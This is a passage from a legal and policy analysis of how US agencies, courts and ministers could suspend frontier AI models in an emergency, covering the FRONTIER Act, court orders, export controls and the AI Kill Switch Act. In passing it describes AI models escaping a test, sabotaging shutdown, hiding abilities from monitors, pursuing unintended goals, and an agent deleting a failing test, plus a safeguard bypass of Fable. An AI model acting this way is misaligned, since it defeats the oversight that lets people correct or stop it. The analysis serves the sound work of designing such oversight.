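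Putting the analysts and the decider in one agency does not guarantee speed. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the model could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA had the legal power to ground the model but judged that it could keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second aircraft crashed the following March.

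The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second crash. Ethiopian investigators published their final report on that crash in December 2022. If the FAA had been required to wait for that report, the aircraft would have stayed in service for more than three years after the crash. Any rule that makes a suspension order depend on a technical finding therefore has to accept a preliminary one.

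The comparison with accident investigators is weaker on prevention. They usually start work after a crash, whereas an AI safety institute tests a model before anything has gone wrong and has to estimate what it might do. Its findings will therefore be less certain than a crash investigator's, which is a reason for another body to review them before they bind anyone, at least when there is time.

### Findings that force a decision

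Several designs would give an institute's findings some force without letting it issue orders.

One option is to require the government to respond to an institute's recommendations. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to state in writing whether it will follow the recommendation and, if not, why. In an AI emergency, the deadline would have to be hours. Suppose an institute reports at 2 a.m. that a model is attacking outside systems. The law could give the Secretary of Commerce until 8 a.m. to issue a provisional order to the developer and the compute provider, or to sign a written refusal. Congress could later learn from the refusal who had received the warning and what they had thought of it.

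The law also has to specify what happens if the institute does not respond by the deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal for evaluations before release, CAISI would test the model and recommend changes but could not block the release. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan calls the result "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement", and notes that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. By contrast, Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modeled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

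For an emergency, the equivalent of Khan's extension would be a short automatic pause if the Secretary did not answer. The institute would then be deciding in the Secretary's place, which may be tolerable for 24 hours but would be much harder to defend for 45 days.

A second design requires a technical finding from the institute before anyone can issue an order, so that a minister cannot suspend a model for political reasons and look for evidence afterwards. But this also gives the institute a veto, which is dangerous because the institute has no permanent director and may have too few staff to respond at night. The July text of the FRONTIER Act takes a middle course, since a provisional order needs no technical assessment and a final order may need one. A better version of this design would allow the first order without a finding but require one within days to keep the order in force.

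The SAFE AI Act draft divides power differently, between CAISI and the Secretary of Commerce. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require developers to observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. CAISI would thus make binding decisions on questions that allow months of study, while the Secretary would make binding emergency decisions when there may be only hours to act.

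Alerts can also come from outside government. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but need not. An alert gives the Commission a documented reason to investigate the developer but does not suspend anything.

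The closest equivalent in the FRONTIER Act is the duty of licensed verifiers, whom developers pay, to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. The July text also creates a confidential channel for incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that any member of the public can use this channel, including a developer's employees, but that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft. An employee could lose their job for sending a warning, and presumably so could a technician at a compute provider.

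### CAISI's place in the FRONTIER Act

That earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have formally established CAISI in the Commerce Department to develop voluntary guidelines and standards, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for three years, ten times CAISI's present budget, and let the government pay technical experts above the usual scale.

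*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill for dropping all of this. The bill never mentions CAISI and transfers most of CAISI's intended duties to the new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary would have to consult that Under Secretary before suspending a model, but neither would have to consult the people who had tested the model.

A separate bill could make the division worse. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced the bill in June, which would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) would place the center under the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, the testers would work for one under secretary while another advised on emergency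 orders.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best* defends relying on outside verifiers, arguing that the AI industry's specialists have more capacity than the government and an incentive to compete. Khan weakens this case by pointing out that governments normally accredit private assessors when there are too many assessments to do themselves, and there are only about five frontier developers.

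Trahan's November revision does not seem to answer the criticism. Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill still leaves testing to independent verifiers, and they mention CAISI only in connection with the SAFE AI Act. The final wording could still give CAISI a role in emergencies. For instance, it could require the Secretary to ask CAISI for a preliminary opinion as soon as an emergency begins. The Secretary could act before receiving the opinion, but would have to send it to the developer and the compute provider within a day of the order.

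## A court that orders suspension without first hearing the customer

A judge can also order a suspension, but only after someone asks for one. In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue an ex parte order, which is one made after hearing only the applicant. The party not heard would usually be the developer, who is the compute provider's customer.

### The requirements of Rule 65(b)

Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs temporary restraining orders, the fastest kind of federal injunction. The applicant must be a party to a lawsuit. If a model seemed dangerous, the applicant would probably be the federal government, although a company whose systems the model was attacking could also sue. The applicant also needs a legal claim, because the rule provides only a procedure. No federal statute gives an agency a claim simply because an AI model threatens a catastrophe.

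To get an order without notice, the applicant must present specific facts under oath that clearly show immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it. The judge then applies the general test from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) by considering whether the applicant is likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm, whether the balance of hardship favors the applicant, and whether an injunction serves the public interest.

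The order expires after at most 14 days. The judge can extend it by the same period for good cause, but a longer extension needs the restrained party's consent. The judge must hear the request for a longer injunction as early as possible, and the restrained party can ask the court to dissolve the order on two days' notice or less. A developer restrained on June 1 could therefore be in court by June 3, while under the July text of the FRONTIER Act it might wait more than six weeks for a judge.

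Private applicants normally have to post security to compensate the restrained party if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt, so a developer it wrongly shut down would have no security to claim against.

### Binding the company that owns the machines

An applicant with a claim against the compute provider can name the provider as a defendant. Otherwise, an order against the developer might bind the provider for acting in concert with the developer. The decisions on website hosts and Cloudflare would apply directly because the order comes from a court rather than an agency.

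A third route is the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their other orders effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers that gambling suspects dialed. The Court did so even though the company had done nothing wrong, because the suspects were using its lines, helping took little effort, and the FBI could not record the numbers without its help.

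A provider hosting a dangerous workload is at least as closely involved, and its help may be just as necessary. Cost is the harder issue, because disconnecting a frontier developer could cost the provider a lot of revenue. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to use the All Writs Act to make Apple unlock a suspect's iPhone, partly because of the burden on Apple.

The All Writs Act would help most if a thief ran stolen weights on rented machines. The developer could sue the unknown thief, and the judge could order the host to shut down the account. In December 2024, Microsoft similarly sued ten unnamed people for using stolen customer credentials to access its AI services, and won an order to seize a website they relied on.

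If an order names only the provider, the developer loses its service but may have to ask the judge's permission to join the case before it can object. Naming the developer as well avoids that delay.

### How fast courts have acted against botnets

In April 2011, the Justice Department went to a federal court in Connecticut over Coreflood, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Coreflood had infected more than two million computers and was stealing banking passwords. The complaint is dated April 11, and Judge Vanessa Bryant issued a restraining order against 13 unidentified defendants the next day.

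The order let the government take over the internet domains that Coreflood used and direct infected computers to substitute servers, which sent the malicious program a command to stop. Signals from infected computers in the United States fell from nearly 800,000 on April 13 to fewer than 100,000 on April 22. The judge granted a longer injunction on April 25, within the 14-day limit.

Microsoft has used the same procedure many times as a private applicant. It sued the operators of the TrickBot botnet in Virginia on October 6, 2020, and obtained an order within a day. That order is a close precedent for suspending a workload, because it allowed Microsoft and its partners to have hosting companies disable specific internet addresses, block access to the data on the servers, and stop serving the operators. Microsoft sued the people behind Lumma, a password-stealing program, in Atlanta on May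 13, 2025. On May 21 it announced that about 2,300 domains had been disabled, so the order took eight days at most.

These cases show that a judge can act within a day against infrastructure whose operators nobody has identified, and that companies that have done nothing wrong will carry out the order. That speed is partly misleading, because each applicant had prepared long before it applied for an order. Security researchers had been publishing work on Coreflood since at least 2008, and Microsoft and its partners had analyzed about 61,000 samples of TrickBot. In a case involving a frontier model, the government might have only a few hours of logs, and engineers might disagree about how to interpret them.

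Judges can act quickly without preparation if the facts are simple. In March 2025, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the deportation of five Venezuelan men on a Saturday morning, hours after their lawyers had sued. The judge needed no technical knowledge to see that a plane might leave that day.

The balance of hardship is easy to judge for a botnet's command server, because nobody has a lawful use for it. It is harder to judge for a frontier model, which may have millions of lawful users and whose developer may be breaking no law. The reason for secrecy is also weaker, because a frontier developer has lawyers the government can call, whereas criminals would move their servers if they heard about the application. Secrecy might still make sense if the model could read the developer's internal messages, or if the developer had already refused to stop.

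The botnet applicants could also list the addresses they wanted disabled, whereas the government may not know which machines are running a model, and copies can move. TrickBot's operators added 59 servers within days of the order, and Microsoft and its partners had to track those down too. An order listing specific machines should therefore also cover any new capacity that the same customer rents.

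A day is also too long for some incidents. The runaway training run at OpenAI in September 2026 ended within about three hours, before the government could have prepared sworn evidence. Courts are better suited to dangers that last for days, such as when a developer refuses to withdraw a model or a thief keeps restarting it.

### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic has proposed a statute that would give the government the legal claim it now lacks. Its framework for AI regulation, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), includes court enforcement as one of several options for blocking unsafe models. Under this option, an agency would have to sue instead of imposing a remedy itself. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests either fast-tracked lawsuits or provisional measures that would lapse if a court did not uphold them.

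In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text last edited on September 29, with an empty findings section and penalty amounts still in brackets. One of its three possible titles is the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act. Anthropic's name does not appear in it, but the company confirmed that it was circulating the draft (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026).

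The Commerce Department would petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The danger would have to be imminent and meet nearly the same test as in the FRONTIER Act, including its thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The News International reports that no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

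Much of the warning would come from outside evaluators, who would assess each large developer every 180 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to Commerce. If the evaluator noticed a danger in the first week of a month-long assessment, Commerce might not learn of it until weeks later, and no one could draft a petition until then.

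Neither Hashim nor The News International mentions a power to suspend a model without notice. The procedure they describe looks like a contested case, in which both sides present evidence. An ex parte order might still be possible, because the Federal Rules apply to civil cases in district courts unless a statute displaces them. Commerce could probably request a Rule 65(b) order the day it filed its petition, to last until the judge ruled on the 45-day suspension. But the draft also requires the court to consider the harm to the developer, and a judge might hesitate to do that without hearing from the developer. A sentence in the bill saying whether the court may issue ex parte orders could remove the doubt.

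The suspension would bind frontier developers, which Rijo reports means anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^25 operations. A company that only rents out chips is not one. Google would be covered because it trains Gemini, but apparently not as the host for Anthropic's Claude. A thief running stolen weights would not be covered either, having trained nothing. To reach the host in these cases, Commerce would have to rely on Rule 65 or the All Writs Act, as applicants do now.

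The ban on suspensions by other officials could weaken the existing ways to suspend a workload. If a dangerous copy of a model were running on a rented cluster, the Justice Department might ask a court for an order like the one against Coreflood. The host's lawyers could argue that Congress had reserved such requests for Commerce. The Justice Department could answer that the court, not the department, would be suspending the model. A revised bill should say whether the ban stops other departments from seeking such court orders.

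### Whether the draft makes a model harder to stop

AI safety advocates criticized the draft as soon as it leaked. Hashim objects that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, adds that the draft directs the court to weigh the harm of suspension to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model running.

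The complaint about deference is the weaker of the two. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction normally finds the facts independently, even if the applicant is a government agency. A court that had to defer to Commerce would also add little protection against a political decision.

Calvin's point about harm is stronger. Under *Winter*, a judge weighs the hardship to both sides, but the draft lists only the harm that suspension would cause. The judge would still consider the danger when deciding whether the risk was imminent and large enough. But even after finding an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths, the judge could apparently refuse the order because of the cost to the developer's business.

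Calvin also argues that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order blocking a model than it is under existing law. The draft would create a federal route to suspension but stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds. It is uncertain how much difference that limit on the states would make. No state court has yet suspended a frontier model on those grounds, but states are considering stronger laws, and California's recommendations would let its officials order a shutdown.

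Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the company's reply in a statement that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and to guard the power against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed, and said the draft would not replace export controls or other national-security powers. That assurance seems hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by any other agency.

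Mowshowitz thinks the workplace comparison helps the critics. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor can ask a district court to restrain an imminent danger, and the court can act without notice, but an order issued that way can last no more than five days. The Act's threshold is also far lower than the draft's, since a danger that could kill or seriously injure a single worker is enough.

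| | Rule 65(b) | Workplace safety, section 13 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Any party with a legal claim | Secretary of Labor | Commerce Department |
| Danger required | Immediate, irreparable harm to the applicant | Death or serious physical harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Order without notice | Yes | Yes | None reported; Rule 65(b) may apply |
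| Length of first order | Up to 14 days | Up to 5 days without notice | 45 days |
| Main addressee | The defendant | The employer | The developer |

Mowshowitz wants the model taken offline before the case is argued, because some harms from frontier AI could be permanent. He also notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Hashim reports that these evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits. Commerce would then have to prove its case with evidence from an evaluator the developer had chosen and was perhaps paying.

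Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never published the June 12 order that led the company to withdraw two models. A court petition would have required the government to state its reasons to a judge. This interest helps explain, without making the proposal wrong, why the draft guards more carefully against ordering an unjustified suspension than against failing to order a justified one.

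Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law, which was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The new text would make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Cimino offered only to discuss the court procedure further.

### The injunction dispute in the Senate

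The same disagreement seems to have held up a separate Senate bill, which Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the talks the most likely source of legislation that year, but described disputes over how far the bill should go.

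By late October the senators were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...* attributes this report to the news outlet Punchbowl, which cited unnamed sources. Anthropic reportedly pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power".

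That phrase could mean that Commerce would have been able to issue binding orders itself. Anthropic's objection would then be consistent with its own draft, under which only a court can suspend a model. The phrase could also mean that Commerce would have had a standing right to seek injunctions from a court. Anthropic's draft already includes a right of that kind, so the company would then have been objecting to the scope or duration of the power. The first reading fits the draft better, but a two-sentence summary of anonymous accounts is not enough to establish which is correct. Nothing in the report suggests that the disputed power would have applied to compute providers.

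### How independent a judge is with one side's evidence

The case for a court is that its judges are independent. Federal judges hold office for life, and neither Commerce nor a developer can dismiss them. But in an ex parte application, the judge sees only the applicant's evidence, and few judges could tell from server logs whether a model was escaping or merely malfunctioning.

Microsoft's action against No-IP, a company that provides internet addresses, shows the risk of issuing an order without hearing the other side. On June 19, 2014, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for an ex parte order, arguing that criminals were using No-IP's service to control infected computers. The judge agreed a week later and gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft intended to block only the malicious traffic, but a technical error also cut off large numbers of legitimate customers.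 No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it and said it would have removed the abusive accounts if asked. In the settlement that July, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

A phone call to No-IP before the order could have exposed both problems. No-IP knew how much traffic its service carried, and the judge had no other source for that information. A compute provider would similarly know which other customers shared a cluster and whether it could isolate the suspect workload. The government might have a reason not to warn the developer, but it would rarely have a reason not to consult the provider, unless the two were the same company.

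More judges do not necessarily help if they all depend on the same applicant for information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests for secret surveillance, approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, each signed by a different judge. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, including the omission of facts that weakened the government's case.

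A judge without technical expertise can still catch some problems with an application. The applicant has to swear to specific facts, and in most states legal ethics rules require a lawyer appearing ex parte to disclose the important facts on both sides. The judge can ask why the government wants a whole account suspended when the evidence concerns one model, or why it is acting against one developer but not a rival with the same problem. Judges are therefore likely to be better at detecting a pretext or an overly broad order than at estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

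Congress could give the judge a second source of technical advice. Since 2015 the surveillance court has had a list of outside specialists, including experts in communications technology, that it can appoint to advise it or argue against the government. The district court in Washington could keep a similar list of AI engineers with security clearances and no financial ties to frontier developers. An engineer on call could question the government's witness within an hour or two. If that took too long, the judge could issue a 48-hour order and hear the developer, the compute provider and the engineer before extending it.

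## National-security officials and ministers

National-security officials and ministers can act on their own information, at any hour, and often without explaining themselves to anyone outside government, whereas a judge has to wait until someone applies with sworn evidence. In the United States, the president and several cabinet secretaries have such powers. The Secretary of Commerce is one of them because the Commerce Department, which might one day regulate AI, already controls exports. In Australia and the United Kingdom, the powers belong mainly to ministers.

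None of the bills written for AI emergencies has passed, so an official who wants to stop a model today has to rely on a broad reading of an older law on exports, sanctions, war or telecommunications. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to take two versions of a frontier model out of service.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released the two versions on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody had objected.

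On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials after its researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to Anthropic, the government phoned it at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The models stayed up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable.

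Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports a different account from the government. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Other officials said they had spent hours seeking the company's cooperation. Amodei argued in the calls that the bypass was narrow. Whichever account is right, officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic before they used a legal power. They issued a binding order less than a day after Amazon's first call, and Anthropic carried it out in less than five hours.

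### An export license as a shutdown order

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The letter did not order Anthropic to shut anything down. The restriction applied to most foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

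The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to specific Chinese customers. No earlier letter had come close to covering every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two grounds the department relied on. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

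Both grounds require an export, and it is doubtful that there was one. A person who uses Fable sends a question to Anthropic's machines and gets an answer back, but the model's weights do not move. The department's export bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. As law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law. The House would hardly have needed to do so if the department already had the power.

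Commerce could answer that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules already exempt the compiled form of a program when a company shows it to a foreigner inside the United States, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, and access to a model looks similar. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter covered the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer.

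The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while the letter applied equally to Canadians, Germans and Russians. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, and he is right that export law can cover weights. The case for applying it to ordinary use of a model, which the letter ended, is much weaker.

No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. A challenge would have been hard anyway, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute under which companies normally sue federal agencies. A challenger must instead show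 that the department acted outside its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

Export law is also limited because it governs who may receive a technology, not what the technology does. This limit matters more for future emergencies. The letter left Anthropic free to run both models for American users and staff, if it could have told them apart from foreign ones. A ban on foreign customers would do very little to stop a model that was autonomously attacking other systems.

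### The evidence

The letter gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that officials had described the problem only orally. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass essentially meant asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

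Anthropic later added a serious detail from Amazon's report, that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

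The government's case is mostly assertion. Sacks said the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nobody has explained the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The department has not published any such analysis.

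Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but outsiders can check its claim about the other models. On the public evidence, the bypass was well short of an imminent catastrophe. Classified evidence might change that judgment, but nobody outside the government can tell whether any exists.

### What the cloud platforms did

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sold access to both models, as did Anthropic itself. That evening, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (Reuters, *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*). Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has a copy of the AWS status notice, timed at the equivalent of 9:26 p.m. in Washington, about four hours after the letter reached Anthropic. Other Anthropic models kept running on AWS.

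The letter was addressed to Anthropic, which complied, and AWS acted at Anthropic's request. If Anthropic had refused, the letter would not clearly have obliged AWS to do anything. Under the department's theory, though, a cloud company that lets foreigners query a hosted model is also exporting, so Lutnick could presumably have sent AWS its own letter. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI products through the cloud could face the same treatment. The theory would not apply as easily to a provider that only rents out chips, because such a provider gives nobody access to the model.

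### The terms of restoration

The restrictions had no end date. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what evidence had justified the action, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who in the administration would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. When asked a similar question in July, Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that letters of this kind did not require one.

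Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on June 26. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, but the letter did not mention Fable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access through its own services on July 1 and said AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform would follow as quickly as possible.

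In return, Anthropic had blocked the technique that Amazon found. It also promised the government early access to future models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, advance copies of its reports on attackers, a team for joint research and a significant allocation of computing power for government tests. Some of this extended work that was already under way. None of it came from a published rule, and a rival whose model was withdrawn could not tell from the June papers what it would have to offer. The new safeguard also blocks more of users' harmless programming requests than the old one did.

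### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of the four signatories, introduced H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The sponsor's text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days earlier, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

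This role would be new for CISA, which can currently issue emergency cybersecurity directives only to civilian federal agencies. The bill would let its parent department give orders to private companies, require them to keep a working means of shutting down their models, and inspect their premises to check that they had obeyed.

The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would qualify, provided it happened outside structured testing:

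- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

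These triggers are looser than those in the FRONTIER Act because concealment or loss of control would be enough even if nobody had been hurt or was about to be. They are also stricter, because the incident must already have happened. If intelligence showed that a terrorist group was a day away from using a model to release a pathogen, but the model had done nothing its developer would call misbehavior, the Secretary apparently could not order a suspension until people had died.

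The definition of loss of control is also very broad. It could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, because the agent is pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. The bill's main safeguard against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it is. The exclusion for structured testing, on the other hand, could delay an order that is needed. Lawyers could argue for days over whether it covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test.

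Under the bill, an order would take effect without a hearing and have no set expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer. This is a weak form of appeal, since the official who issued the order would judge it, and silence would count as a refusal.

The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., at any time in the first 60 days, and the text does not seem to require it to petition the Secretary first. That is much faster access to a judge than under the July text of the FRONTIER Act. But the bill sets no deadline for the court or for the report Congress would receive, and it does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

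CISA might learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report it, compared with 72 hours for a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act.

The order could apply to a compute provider only if the provider meets the bill's definition of a "covered entity". The company must operate a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, or a system that contains such a model. It must also offer that technology to others through a hosted service or similar channel and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

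A company that only rents out chips would probably fail all three tests, because its customer operates the model, sells it and collects the money. AWS might pass them for models it sells through its own hosted service, if sales were large enough, but not for machines it leases to Anthropic. Google would qualify because of Gemini. The bill would still be a poor basis for ordering Google to suspend Claude workloads that Anthropic runs on Google's machines, because it refers to stopping a covered entity's own technology.

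Even some developers might not be covered. A court would probably read "such technology" to mean all of a company's frontier models. But if it means one particular model, nobody would be covered for a model released in June until the following January, because that model has no revenue from the previous year. A model kept inside the laboratory is a harder case because the developer does not offer it to anyone, which could leave out the research model that escaped at OpenAI in September.

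The bill includes a way to close the gap over providers. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule, within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The measures the Secretary is to consider include cutting a model's "compute allocation", which a provider can do. Homeland Security could therefore try to cover large compute providers by rule, though a provider might sue, arguing that the statute's three tests exclude a company that operates no model. Congress could avoid that lawsuit by naming compute providers in the bill.

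### Older US powers that could reach a provider

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the legal basis for most US sanctions. It lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the country. Once the Treasury has blocked a person's property, every American company, including any compute provider, must stop doing business with that person.

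This power works well against a foreign group that can be identified. If such a group was running stolen weights on machines it rented in Ohio, the Treasury could name the group, and the provider would have to close its account. Since 2015 an executive order has allowed such action against people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad. But the Treasury has to identify somebody, and a model acting by itself is not a person whose property it can block. An American developer's malfunctioning model, running in an American data center, would also normally involve no foreign threat or foreign property.

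The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if the Treasury had used this act against Anthropic in June, it would have had an even weaker legal case than the Commerce Department. Congress has barred using the act to control "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. That exception would probably matter less to an order about renting chips. The essay also notes that the Treasury has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

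Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a direct power to order a shutdown. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president may close any facility for "wire communication" or put it under government control, and must compensate the owner. The act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to sending signals by cable, and the 2010 debate over an "internet kill switch" was partly about how broadly that definition applies.

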